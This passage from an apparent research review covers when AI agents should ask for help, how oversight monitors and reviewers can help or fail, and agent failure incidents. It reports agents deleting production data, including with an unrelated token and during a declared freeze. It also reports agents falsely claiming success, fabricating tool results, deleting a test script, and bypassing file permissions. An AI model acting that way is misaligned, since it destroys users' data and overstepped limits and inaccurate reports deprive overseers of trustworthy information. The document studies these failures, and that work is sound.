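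| UALA, agreement among samples | 39.8 (1,183) | 63.8 (234) |

Both versions beat ReAct with far fewer calls. On HotpotQA, however, a majority vote without tools did about as well, so the searches added little. The StrategyQA result is better evidence that the signal improved decisions, since UALA answered 16 more questions correctly than the majority vote.

The token-based score for HotpotQA also has a flaw, at least as the paper defines it. The method rescales the probabilities of the answer's tokens to add up to 1, then takes the entropy. If an answer has two tokens and the model is certain of both, the rescaled probabilities are 0.5 each, which gives the highest possible entropy for two tokens, 0.69. If the probability of one token drops to 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.30, even though the model is less certain. The score therefore mostly measures the length of the answer. For yes-no questions,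 the method uses the probability of the single answer token, which avoids this problem.

Han and colleagues simulated the human helper by supplying the correct answer, but this raised the HotpotQA score only to 41.4%. They also tried using the model's stated confidence as the trigger for searching. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the number of searches from 97 to 1,109 and lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 34.4%. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe threshold methods in general as simple but brittle. They add that most methods for deciding whether to call a tool include no plan for handling errors in what it returns.

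Newer agents also use low confidence to trigger another attempt. *Last Step Matters* compared two such rules for deep-research agents. One interrupts the run and has the agent reflect whenever its stated confidence falls below a threshold. The other lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if its final confidence is low, with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave a better combination of accuracy and number of steps for both models on all three benchmarks. The agents already dropped unpromising searches without being told, so the interruptions may have been redundant. The comparison doesn't show how well random restarts would have worked. Restarting is also only an option when the first attempt did no damage.

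### Asking when several actions remain plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan. The model scores a list of possible actions, and a statistical method called conformal prediction removes the implausible ones. The robot acts if only one action is left and asks for help if there are several.

To use conformal prediction, an airline could collect 99 past requests with known correct actions and record the score that the model gave each correct action. For a 90% guarantee, it would use the tenth-lowest score as a cutoff, say 0.15. On a new request, the agent keeps every action that scores at least 0.15. If canceling the June 14 booking scores 0.80 and canceling the June 15 booking scores 0.16, the agent keeps both and asks. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.08, it cancels the June 14 booking.

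The guarantee follows from a simple ranking argument. If the new request resembles the old ones, the score of its correct action is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It misses the cutoff only if it is one of the ten lowest, which has a 10% chance. In general, if $C(x)$ is the set of actions kept for request $x$, $y$ is the correct action and $\varepsilon$ is the chosen error rate, then

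$$\Pr\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

This holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. Poor scores make the sets larger, so the agent asks more often.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all requests, including those where the agent asks. If the agent asks about half of them and its sets for those requests always contain the correct action, up to 20% of its unassisted actions could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. The target also has to reflect how bad a mistake is compared with the benefit of a success. If a mistake loses 100 points and a success gains 10, an agent that is right 90% of the time loses an average of one point per request, even before any penalty for asking questions.

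The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning the new case could have come at any position among the calibration cases. Steps within a run usually violate this assumption because each one depends on what the agent did before. An agent that has opened the wrong customer's file will face choices unlike those in its calibration data.

Even if every step kept its guarantee, the risks could add up. Lin and colleagues note that without a model of how the steps depend on each other, the best general bound on the risk over $T$ steps is $T$ times the risk per step. For ten steps at 10% each, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. They describe a 2026 method that sets the cutoffs for all stages of a pipeline together, so one guarantee covers the whole process. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues, in which robots often went ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could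 physically do.

### Choosing the question

Once an agent has decided to ask, it still has to choose a question. One approach, which goes back to work on experimental design in the 1950s, is to maximize expected information gain. Let $\theta$ be what the customer wants, $h$ the history, $q$ a question, $a$ its answer and $H$ the entropy. The expected gain is

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta \mid h) - \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[H(\theta \mid h, q, a)\big]$$

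Suppose a customer wants to cancel one of four equally likely bookings, two to Paris and two to Rome. The entropy is 2 bits. Asking whether the trip is to Paris always leaves two candidates, so it gains 1 bit. Asking whether it is one particular booking gains only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no and leave three candidates. If the bookings are on different dates, asking for the date gains the full 2 bits.

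According to Lin and colleagues, the agent in Deng and colleagues (2026) uses this rule to pick clarifying questions and asks only if the best question's expected gain outweighs the burden of the interaction. Of the other 2026 methods in the survey, some have coding agents choose between asking about a vague instruction and making an assumption, and others ask the user only when ambiguity outweighs missing knowledge.

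Information gain differs from the value of information because it ignores payoffs. Say the agent is 90% sure which booking to cancel but has no idea whether the customer wants a confirmation by email or text. Asking about the confirmation gains 1 bit, while asking about the booking gains only 0.47 bits. But if canceling the wrong booking loses 100 points, the answer about the booking is worth 10 points. If sending the wrong type of confirmation loses half a point, the answer about the confirmation is worth a quarter of a point, which is less than the agent loses by asking.

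### Would stepping in change the outcome?

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that a high risk of failure isn't by itself a reason to intervene. An overseer should instead compare what would happen with and without the intervention. They define the intervention advantage of an action $i$ after history $h$ as

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid i, h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h]$$

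where the utility $U$ includes the cost of intervening. If the intervention is a question, and the agent would otherwise take its best available action, this equals the value of information minus the cost of asking.

Risk and advantage can point in opposite directions. In the example below, success is worth 10, failure is worth 0, and handing the case to a person costs 1:

| | Unsure which of two bookings to cancel | Customer wants a seat on a full flight |
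|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure if the agent continues | 30% | 80% |
| Risk of failure if a person takes over | 5% | 80% |
| Value of continuing | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Value of handing over | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Intervention advantage | +1.5 | −1.0 |

A monitor that hands over every run with a risk above 50% would send the person the run where the flight is full, which they can't fix, but leave the agent to guess between the bookings.

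Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in ALFWorld, with agents based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replayed each run to a chosen point, then tried every option from there: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert, or quit for a score of zero. Using these results, they trained simple predictors to choose an option from the run so far. They measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen option did than the best one. In one comparison, they kept the inputs and the type of predictor the same and changed only what it learned to predict:

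| Training target | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Utility of both options | 0.069 |

The expert's advantage over the agent did slightly worse than the utility of handing over because the agent could also quit. If the expert would do better than the agent but still fail, the advantage is positive even though quitting is best.

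Better calibration didn't improve the decisions. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed at every level of risk. Recalibration can't separate them because it keeps the scores in the same order. For one confidence score, it reduced calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged at 0.318.

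The expert in those experiments always knew the right moves. A more realistic test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 as the expert. When tasks were handed over according to failure risk, GPT-5.4 received 48% of them and the overall success rate was 37%. A controller trained on the results of each option handed over 35% and had a success rate of 45%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%.

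This is direct evidence that a better signal can improve an agent's decisions, although the practical benefit was small. Success scored 1 and failure −1, so a task with less than an even chance of success wasn't worth attempting. The new controller scored only 0.030 higher than quitting every task at the first decision, while the controller based on failure risk scored 0.136 lower than quitting. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from giving up on hopeless tasks.

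### Accurate alarms that make agents worse

An intervention can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The model had an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. Whenever the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the transcript.

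On HotpotQA, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 35–39%. Two other agents lost up to 7 points, and none improved. Calibrating the predictor did not prevent the losses.

To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues let $p$ be the agent's normal failure rate, $r$ the share of failures that the intervention rescues and $d$ the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by

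$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so the intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and disrupted about 56% of its successes. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test, adding a warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

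They recommend running such a pilot before deploying a monitor. But at a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks yield only five or six successes, so the estimate of $d$ is rough. Chance also affects both rates, because an agent that attempts the same tasks twice will succeed on different ones even without an intervention.

The type of intervention probably matters too. Unlike an answer from the customer or a correct database record, a warning that the run will probably fail doesn't identify the problem or give the agent new facts about the task.

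### Measuring where a check helps

Ordinary logs are a poor guide to which checks are worthwhile. If operators mostly review risky tool calls, reviewed calls may fail more often than unreviewed ones even when the reviews help. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing at random which calls to review. Each time a customer service agent in τ-bench's online store proposed a tool call, there was a 50% chance that a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, would review it. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

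Reviewing order cancellations and item changes made an agent based on GPT-5 nano more likely to complete the task. The effect of reviewing payment changes was too uncertain to tell whether it helped. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details helped.

Sawarni and colleagues then tested nine review rules with GPT-5 nano, each in a separate run. Each rule required review of every call of one type and no others. The estimated success rate was higher under all nine rules than with no review. An operator with a limited budget could use such estimates to decide which calls to review first.

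In a second test, where the agent operated a simulated phone, reviewing calls that build a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). For all time and calculation tools together, the estimate was 1.8 points, and the interval included zero. The researchers examined 49 groups of calls without correcting for multiple comparisons, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. Both agents used fairly small models, and a stronger agent might gain less from the same reviewer.

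### What checking costs

Some checks take time but add little evidence. Zhang and colleagues had a model check its own answers to grade-school math problems and try again. A controller trained on the results of this check reduced regret by only about 0.03 compared with one based on failure risk. When they replaced the check with the correct answer, the reduction rose to 0.127, which suggests the original check was too weak for better timing to help much.

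An agent that waits for stronger evidence of failure may act too late to recover. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed robot runs to find the last moment at which the robot could still have succeeded, either by continuing or by starting a recovery routine. It found such a moment in 34 runs, typically around step 64 of 220, and alarms often came after it. Neither option could have saved the other 32 runs. For an airline agent, the best time to hand over a cancellation is before it takes effect, even if the evidence of a mistake would be clearer afterward.

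Helping too early is also common. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models tutoring students on brain teasers interrupted often, and earlier than human tutors did, even when the student would have found the answer alone. In an "oracle" condition, the models interrupted fewer than 3% of the students who would have succeeded. This suggests the models' main problem was that they couldn't tell which students needed help.

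*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this burden by how many questions an agent asks, how often people ignore or reject its interventions, and how long they take to get back to what they were doing. It also recommends reporting results over a range of thresholds instead of only the best one.

Human reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending them too many cases can make an agent less safe, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding them with requests. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and ten are wrong. A reviewer who sees all 200 might catch 60% of the errors, or six. If the agent sends only the 20 riskiest actions, which include seven of the errors, the reviewer has time to read them properly and might catch 95% of the seven, or between six and seven. The reviewer would then catch slightly more errors on average while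 checking a tenth as many actions.

An operator can also avoid some of these decisions by restricting the agent's tools in advance. Lin and colleagues call this capability gating, and note that it can limit the worst outcomes even when confidence in individual actions is unreliable. An airline could let its agent look up any booking but allow only human staff to cancel a nonrefundable ticket.

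## What goes wrong when agents act without checking

Reviews and clarifying questions only help if someone recognizes that an action is in doubt. Some of the most expensive agent failures so far came from actions that looked routine. In each case, something had to be true for the action to work as intended, and the agent never checked it. These unverified beliefs come in five kinds:

| What the agent takes for granted | Example | Cheap check |
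|---|---|---|
| The call had its intended effect | The agent requests seat 12A and the request fails. It tells the customer that 12A is theirs. | Read the booking again |
| The action affects only its target | The agent cancels a booking to remove one passenger. Three other people were on the same booking. | List everyone on the booking first |
| Earlier information still holds | The agent sees two free seats, then discusses fares for ten minutes. It promises a seat without looking again. | Repeat the search before promising |
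| Someone gave permission | The customer asks what it would cost to cancel. The agent cancels. | Ask the customer |
| The task is finished | The customer wants a new flight and a refund for a bag. The agent books the flight and says everything is done. | Compare the result with the request |

An agent that assumes its call worked has done the prediction step of a Bayes filter but skipped the correction step, which would have checked that prediction against an observation. An agent that relies on an old seat count has skipped the prediction step, which would have accounted for how the count may have changed since. The agent that canceled four people's trip had a wrong model of what its action does, so it would have been misled even if it had carried out both steps perfectly.

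Anyone reconstructing an incident has to infer the agent's beliefs from its actions. Agents often explain their actions afterward, sometimes in a dramatic confession. But the model writes that explanation in answer to the user's question, with the damage already in the transcript, so it doesn't show what led to the action.

### Moving files into a folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) summarizes Gupta's own analysis of what happened:

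1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder.
2. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
3. The command to create the folder failed.
4. The agent went ahead and moved the files to the folder's supposed location.
5. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. Each file received the same new name and overwrote the one before it.

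Only the last file survived. The agent's only evidence that the folder existed was that it had tried to create it. Listing the parent folder before moving any files would have exposed the error.

This account depends heavily on Gupta. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to his bug report and to what it calls a purported record of the session. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that his post has since been deleted.

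### Deleting servers from an outdated list

A comparable failure in February 2026 is better documented, because Alexey Grigorev published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. He was setting up a new website with Anthropic's agent Claude Code and Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing the infrastructure it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything listed.

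1. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same setup as his course platform. The agent had advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform started building everything again. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, which it began doing with Amazon's own command-line tool.
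4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform.
5. The agent wrote that it would switch to Terraform's destroy command, since Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the database's automatic snapshots. The platform held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see, and he had the database back about 24 hours after the deletion.

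The agent's belief that the state file listed only duplicates was true until the agent itself replaced the file. Terraform can preview what a destroy command would delete, and that preview would have included the course database.

The agent gave its reason before it acted, so the reason is better evidence than a later explanation. Grigorev made the same mistake. If the agent had asked him to approve the command without showing him the list, he would probably have said yes.

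### Deleting a volume that held production data

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials, found an access token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

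The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, but on Saturday morning his customers had no record of bookings for the people arriving to collect cars.

The agent acted as if the deletion would affect only staging and as if it had permission, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It had been assigned to work in staging, but that was not evidence about which systems used the volume. Looking that up first would have exposed the error.

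Crane had created the token to manage web domains and writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one didn't make that option obvious. Railway later recovered the data, as Leib (2026) confirmed in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

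### Deleting a database during a freeze

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The freeze was an explicit instruction not to act, and the agent could have settled any doubt by asking Lemkin.

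The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database. He tried it anyway, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback also reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost data that was still recoverable.

### How often agents report results they don't have

Incidents like these don't show how common the underlying errors are. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured one of them by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that always failed. Each question required a value that only the tool could supply, such as an account balance. A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value the tool's reply didn't support or an invented reason for declining, such as a privacy policy.

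| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An error or a timeout | 0% |

The overall rate was 14.1%. Some of these answers repeated a garbled string as if it were the balance instead of inventing a number. Only one of the 5,111 responses gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

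Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested agents on longer tasks with real files and databases. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as timeouts, locked databases and truncated results, in 2,100 runs. Every task could still be completed another way.

| Agent | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
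| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Agents gave false answers most often when tool results were truncated, in 38.3% of those runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them access to a file. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. Checking the table's row count would have revealed that rows were missing.

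Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained about 6% of the variance in false answers and the model about 4%. In their data, the type of fault therefore mattered more than the model, as they conclude, but other factors accounted for most of the variance.

#### Claiming that the task is done

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what agents say at the end of failed tasks, using 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by models from 2025 and early 2026. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and about 48% of failed retail runs. Because most runs succeeded, these false claims occurred in about one in ten of all runs. Among failed runs, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

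Advani's program labeled these messages by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" in runs the benchmark marked as failures. The label could therefore also apply to a message from an agent that booked the wrong flight and accurately reported booking it. People who checked a sample agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

A second test avoids the problem of wording. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded a result, it recorded "success" in 75.8%. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o. Those that falsely claimed success had typically looked up a lot of information and changed little or nothing.

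#### Continuing after a reported error

Agents sometimes continue even after receiving feedback that an action failed. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collected cases in which coding agents ran a test, received errors and submitted their work anyway, including one agent that deleted the test script before submitting. *From Language to Action* (2026) found that language models controlling a simulated robot could also report success on tasks they had failed.

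Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested six open models in ALFWorld. The strongest still solved 75% of unfamiliar games when every observation was blank, because the game also lists the available actions, which reveal which objects are present. The same model almost never retried an action the game reported as failed. A high score in ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence that an agent checks what its actions did.

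### How much is a missing belief to blame?

A better belief would probably have prevented most of these losses, but so would other changes:

| Incident | A check by the agent | A safer tool | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | List the parent folder | A move command that fails if the folder is missing | Little help, because the task required moving files |
| DataTalks.Club | List what the command would delete | Deletion protection on the database | A separate account for the new site |
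| PocketOS | Look up what used the volume | A delay before deletion | A token limited to web domains |
| Replit | Ask Lemkin | An enforced freeze | No access to the production database |

The incidents alone can't show which cause matters most. Fortune (2026) traced the DataTalks.Club loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, while Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* also lists a mode in which Claude Code acts without asking for permission. Removing any one of several conditions would have prevented the loss, so experiments that change one condition at a time are more informative.

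#### Tool design

In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the same model was honest every time the tool reported an error but dishonest up to 45% of the time when the tool reported "OK". This is a strong reason to blame the tools, but the model already had the evidence it needed, because a value replaced by "[REDACTED]" is visibly missing.

Sethi and colleagues then kept the tools the same but added a prompt instruction requiring the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, so the model could evidently recognize most failures once it had to record them. The status line is about the smallest possible belief state, a single variable with two values.

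Two features of the test may exaggerate the benefit. The instruction lists types of failure that closely match the benchmark's categories. Also, every tool call in the benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. The method still needs a test with tools that usually work.

#### Pressure to finish

An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues helps separate missing beliefs from a tendency to answer no matter what. They kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and still did in 16.0% when it returned an explicit message that the data was unavailable.

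An agent that has read such a message can't have mistaken it for complete data, so the remaining false answers must have another cause. Some may be mistakes made while trying another way to get the answer. The explicit message cut DeepSeek-V4's rate of false answers from 25% to 0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 37% to 33%, so unnoticed bad data seems to explain DeepSeek's false answers but few of Llama's.

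Prompts can also make dishonest responses more common. Sethi and colleagues tested the standard prompts of two popular agent frameworks, CrewAI and LlamaIndex, under the same conditions. The rate of dishonest responses was 24.7% with CrewAI's prompt, which has firmer instructions to give a final answer, and 13.4% with LlamaIndex's. None of the nine frameworks they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

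Training probably matters too. The models in Advani's study had the same airline and retail tools, yet their rates of false success differed by a factor of six. But none of these experiments varied the training, so they can't show that rewarding completion caused the difference.

#### Excessive permissions

The capability gating described earlier would have protected PocketOS. With a token restricted to web domains, the agent would have deleted nothing, even if it had held the same false belief. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark that judges coding agents by the state they leave a project in, also concludes that refusing unsafe requests isn't enough and that agents must choose operations that need the least access.

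Benchmarks can encourage agents to bypass restrictions without checking why they exist. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents could get around a "permission denied" error by changing the file's permissions. When the researchers allowed this, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as recovery, which is reasonable in a sandbox, but in a company someone may have locked the file on purpose. The PocketOS agent also responded to an access problem by finding another way to get access.

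### Checks that need no probabilities

An agent can list a folder after creating it even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. Reading the state back like this after every write would have stopped the Gemini CLI failure, although none of these studies measures the effect of doing this alone.

The closest evidence comes from telecom support in τ²-bench, where customers can look at their own phones and tell the agent whether a fix worked. Agents falsely claimed success in 3% of failed runs there, compared with 45–48% in the other two domains. Advani is cautious about attributing the gap to these checks, because telecom tasks differ in other ways.

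Kaynar and colleagues tested a program that looks for the final answer's main values in the tool results, recalculates simple totals and gives the agent one chance to revise if something doesn't match. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also advised the agent after errors and checked whether it had answered the right question. Together, these measures reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. The stronger model's advice probably accounts for part of the gain.

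The system helped much less with truncated data, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows agrees with those rows, so catching this error requires evidence from a different source, such as a separate count of the rows.

Instructions have the same limitation. Telling agents to report missing data and never invent values lowered false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it didn't lower them when the data was truncated, because agents can't report a gap they haven't noticed.

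#### Asking another model to read the transcript

Reading an agent's transcript is a poor substitute for checking the state. Advani had five language models judge from transcripts whether agents had actually succeeded. The best combination of model and prompt had an AUROC of 0.64, even though some judges also received the full task specification. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages.

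A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. An operator who reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of each business, since its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

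#### Dry runs and reversible actions

In the DataTalks.Club incident, Terraform's list of planned changes, a form of dry run, alerted Grigorev to the missing state file, though too late to prevent some duplicates. Nobody looked at such a list before the destroy command ran. Grigorev now reads every plan himself and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

Making actions reversible works even if neither the agent nor the user notices a mistake in time to prevent it. At Railway, a volume deleted through the website could already be restored for 48 hours, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the PocketOS agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay there. The delay reduces the harm from a mistake, so by the earlier calculation, fewer actions need a check beforehand.

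After Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent (Fortune, 2025). According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back development work never affects the production database, which has its own recovery system.

An undo feature has to survive the action it is meant to reverse. Grigorev's snapshots were deleted along with his database, and the PocketOS backups that Crane could see were lost in the same way. Grigorev now keeps additional backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a query to check that the data is there.
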